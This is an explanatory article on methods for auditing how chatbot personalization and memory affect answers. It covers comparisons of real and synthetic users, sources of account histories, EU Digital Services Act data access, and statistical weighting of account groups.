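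An auditor running this test on ChatGPT today could have each participant ask every question in both a Personalized and an Unpersonalized temporary chat, in random order. The difference between the answers would reflect custom instructions as well as memory. The auditor could also send an API request at the same moment, to rule out differences caused by asking on different dates. A fresh account on the participant's own device and connection would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the existing account.

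The 2025 data could also provide a rough check. Of the 400 ChatGPT users, 162 had no saved memories. If ChatGPT recommended Tesla to about 35% of them too, saved memories could hardly be the main cause of the gap. The check would not be conclusive, because some of these users may have written custom instructions, and their interests may differ from other users'.

### Stated identities and real accounts

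*Personalization Double Binds* reports a separate survey of 1,200 people about which of 60 tasks they would want a chatbot to personalise. The share who wanted personalisation ranged from 66% for choosing dinner to 21% for writing a simple Python function. All the paper's findings about real accounts come from the 800 in the earlier study, so they don't independently confirm that study.

Of the ChatGPT users, 68% did not know the memory feature existed. Even among those with saved memories, 55% did not know. Most participants had therefore never decided what ChatGPT should remember, so an auditor who carefully curates Maya's memory list gives her an unusual account. About 40% of participants had no saved memories, close to the 36% in Garimella's larger collection of donated data.

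The participants also asked the chatbot what their name was. ChatGPT told 39% of the users who said they had entered a name in the custom instructions that it did not know their name. It offered a name to 36 of the 149 who had not entered one, and 15 of those names were wrong. An auditor therefore can't find out what an account contains by asking the chatbot once. This also applies to the check with a planted fact, because a chatbot that can't give the name of Maya's bicycle may still have it stored.

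Wang, Beeghly and colleagues then compared answers between men and women and between Black and White users, and found few significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighbourhoods.

Synthetic users produced far larger differences than real accounts. The researchers repeated a method from Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues' *Stereotype or Personalization?*, in which each request states the user's identity and asks the model to keep it in mind. GPT-4o mini then recommended the film *Little Women* to every woman and no men, and *Black Panther* to every Black user and 6% of White users. With real accounts, ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther* to one of 400 people, 200 of whom were Black.

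The synthetic test shows how the model can react when a request draws attention to the user's race, while the field data show what users received when they simply asked for a film. Many of their accounts may have held no information about race. The two methods also used different access routes, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. With 200 people in each group, the field study would usually have missed a difference of five percentage points in how often a film came up, so it can't rule out small effects.

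For Maya, this means starting every question with "I'm 13" could greatly exaggerate how much age affects the answers given to teenagers who never mention their age.

The study's overall measure of personalisation also needs a baseline. It counts every recommendation outside the five most common ones as personalised, but random sampling would produce some of those even if the chatbot had no information about the user. Calculating the same measure for repeated answers from one account, then subtracting it, would give a better estimate.

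### Comparing accounts on harmless questions

Wang, Ho and Koyejo suggest that other researchers use field data to check their simulated users. An auditor can't do this directly for the most dangerous questions, because it would be wrong to ask real 13-year-olds to request advice on self-harm or diet pills. The request could also leave a safety note in their accounts.

The auditor can start with harmless questions on nearby subjects, such as sleep before an exam. Sixty teenagers of Maya's age, with their own and their parents' consent, could each ask ten such questions in Personalized temporary chats. The auditor would put the same questions to her test accounts and score all the answers on a feature that matters to the audit, such as whether they suggest talking to an adult. If the rates were 30% for the real teenagers, 32% for Maya's seeded accounts and 48% for her fresh ones, the seeded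 accounts would be the better stand-in for these teenagers.

If the seeded accounts fail this check, the auditor shouldn't use them to estimate a rate for real teenagers. Accounts that pass could still differ from real users' accounts on dangerous questions, which may trigger filters that harmless ones don't. The auditor should also set aside some questions while she adjusts Maya's history. Otherwise, the account may match real users only on the questions she used to tune it.

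Simulated conversations also need to be checked against real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares the messages of real chatbot users with those of language models playing users. The simulated messages were wordier, had fewer grammatical errors and contained much more positive feedback. Simulated users also asked for guidance on methods more often, while real users mostly wanted information or finished text. If a simulated Maya thanks the chatbot after every reply, the audit may never show how the chatbot responds to a teenager who argues. A model trained on real users' messages imitated them more closely, so it may be a better choice for playing Maya.

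### Four ways to obtain real histories

A field evaluation uses each person's account as it is. The auditor can also build test accounts from collected histories or ask the provider for access.

| Source | Who may be missing | Privacy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field evaluation | People who won't sign in for a study or who drop out | Answers can reveal personal details | Payment for every participant and round |
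| Donated exports | People unwilling to share whole chat histories | Very high risk, including for people the donor mentions | Recruitment, secure storage and cleaning |
| Public chat logs | People who wouldn't publish their chats | Lower after removal of personal details | Little money, but a poorer match to real accounts |
| Provider access | Nobody in principle, though the provider may select the data | Users may not know that researchers have access | Applications, negotiation and delay |

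Many participants drop out of field evaluations. About half of the 1,606 people who started Wang, Ho and Koyejo's survey did not finish. Some didn't want to create or log in to a chatbot account, and others found the chatbot too slow. People who worry about privacy were probably more likely to leave, and their accounts may also contain less information. Those who stayed were mostly aged 25 to 44. If a session takes 40 minutes at $12 an hour, paying 800 people costs $6,400 before the recruitment site's fees, and the auditor has to pay again after each major update.

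The answers are also sensitive, because a chatbot often justifies a recommendation with details about the user. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues therefore published the recommended items but not the full replies. Asking for stored memories as well makes recruitment harder. According to their earlier draft, *Personalization in Practice*, many people in the pilot dropped out when they had to share their memory list, while in the main study sharing was optional. Among ChatGPT users with saved memories, 21% shared them without extra pay and 44% did so for an additional $0.40. Even with the extra pay, most users did not share, probably including many with the most sensitive memories.

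Donated exports contain months of real conversations, which the auditor can use to decide how often Maya should chat and about what. In Europe, users can obtain their data under data protection law, as the donors in Dash and colleagues' study did. Even with names removed, an export can identify its donor through a combination of details such as employer, city and family. Garimella judged that 83% of 577 users with at least three saved memories were at medium risk of re-identification from those memories alone. He does not redistribute the data, but other researchers can use his analysis software on exports they collect themselves.

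An account export lacks the provider's experiment assignments and may lack the profile the provider writes in the background, so it can't recreate the original account. Sending a donor's old messages from a new account wouldn't reproduce the original replies. It would also send the donor's private messages to the provider a second time, under a false identity, so the donor's consent has to cover that use. Writing new conversations with the same mix of topics is safer.

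Public logs are the cheapest option. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) notes that WildChat's licence allows reuse and that its creators removed personal information. However, names, places and family details are part of what a memory system would store. In Wang, Ho and Koyejo's study, the simulated users with a history also received only one conversation each, while a regular user may have hundreds. The missing personal details and the short histories could both help explain why those simulated users' answers varied less than real users' did.

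### Access to the provider's data under European law

A provider could avoid most of these problems by drawing a random sample of accounts and running the auditor's questions on protected copies of them. The auditor would receive only rates for each group, so no outsider would read anyone's chats. But she would have to trust the provider's sampling and scoring unless an independent observer could check them.

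Researchers may now have a legal route to some of this data in the European Union. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* describes this as the first such designation for an AI assistant, so researchers studying other assistants, such as Claude, can't rely on this route.

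*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two ways researchers can get data under the Digital Services Act. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request data to study systemic risks in the EU, including risks to minors and mental well-being, or to assess whether the company's measures against those risks are adequate. Article 40(12) also covers researchers without vetted status, including those at nonprofits, but only for data that is publicly accessible on the service. Since most ChatGPT conversations are private, Article 40(12) is unlikely to provide account histories.

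The obligations apply from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) gives a deadline of the end of November, but that is only three months after the designation, and both sources say the companies have four months.

It is unclear whether the law covers ordinary chats. ChatGPT qualified because it can search the web, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. They also see a case for treating ChatGPT's chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Until regulators or courts settle this, an auditor who wants memory data should explain in her request how memory affects ChatGPT's search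 answers as well as its chats. She also needs another source of account histories in case OpenAI refuses.

### Weighting the groups

Once the auditor has a rate for each kind of account, she can estimate the rate for all users by multiplying each group's rate by its share of users and adding the results. Suppose fresh accounts get unsafe advice on 50% of the questions and long-used accounts on 20%, and 10% of users have fresh accounts:

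*0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 20% = 5% + 18% = 23%*

An auditor who tested only fresh accounts would report 50%, more than twice the true figure. If she tested equal numbers of fresh accounts and accounts with history, and averaged the results without weighting them, she would report 35%.

The shares are often uncertain. In this example, the overall rate is 20% plus 30 percentage points times the share of fresh accounts. If that share could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, the overall rate is between 21.5% and 29%. The auditor should report this range unless she has good data on how long users have had their accounts.

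She also has to decide whether to count users or questions, because new users may ask fewer questions than regular ones. If the 10% of users with fresh accounts send only 2% of the questions, the share of all answers that are unsafe is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 20% = 20.6%. The 23% figure is the average risk per question across users.

Larger groups also contribute more to the uncertainty. If each group's rate has a standard error of 5 points, the standard error of the weighted rate is

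*√((0.10 × 5)² + (0.90 × 5)²) ≈ 4.5 points*

Almost all of this error comes from the long-used accounts. Halving their error would bring the total down to about 2.3 points, while halving the error for fresh accounts would barely change it. An auditor who wants an overall rate should therefore spend most of her budget on long-used accounts, even though they take much longer to prepare.

The same reasoning applies to the 800-user study. Half of its participants were Black, a much larger share than in the US population, so the 35% for Tesla is not an estimate for all American users. Weighting the four groups by their shares of the US population would correct the balance between them, but it could not add Asian or Hispanic users, for whom the study set no quota.

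### Bounds for a group nobody tested

When the auditor has no results for a group, she can still calculate the lowest and highest possible overall rates by assuming that the group never gets unsafe advice and then that it always does.

| Group not tested | Lowest overall rate | Highest overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh accounts (10% of users) | 18% | 28% |
| Long-used accounts (90% of users) | 5% | 95% |

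The distance between the two bounds equals the missing group's share of users. If the auditor leaves out fresh accounts, the bounds are 10 points apart. If she leaves out long-used accounts, as audits with newly opened accounts do, she learns almost nothing about the overall rate, however many fresh accounts she tests.

She can narrow the bounds with an assumption if she states it. If a small pilot suggests that long-used accounts get unsafe advice on 10% to 40% of the questions, the overall rate lies between 14% and 41%. These bounds reflect only the uncertainty about the missing group, so she has to add the sampling error for the groups she did test.

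People who drop out of a field evaluation also go untested. If 35% of those who finished Wang, Ho and Koyejo's survey were recommended Tesla, the rate among everyone who started it could be anywhere from 17% to 68%. The true range is probably narrower, because some of those who left had no chatbot account and so were not users. Auditors can reduce this uncertainty by asking about account age, plan and frequency of use at the start of the survey. They can then see which kinds of user dropped out and give more weight to similar people who stayed.
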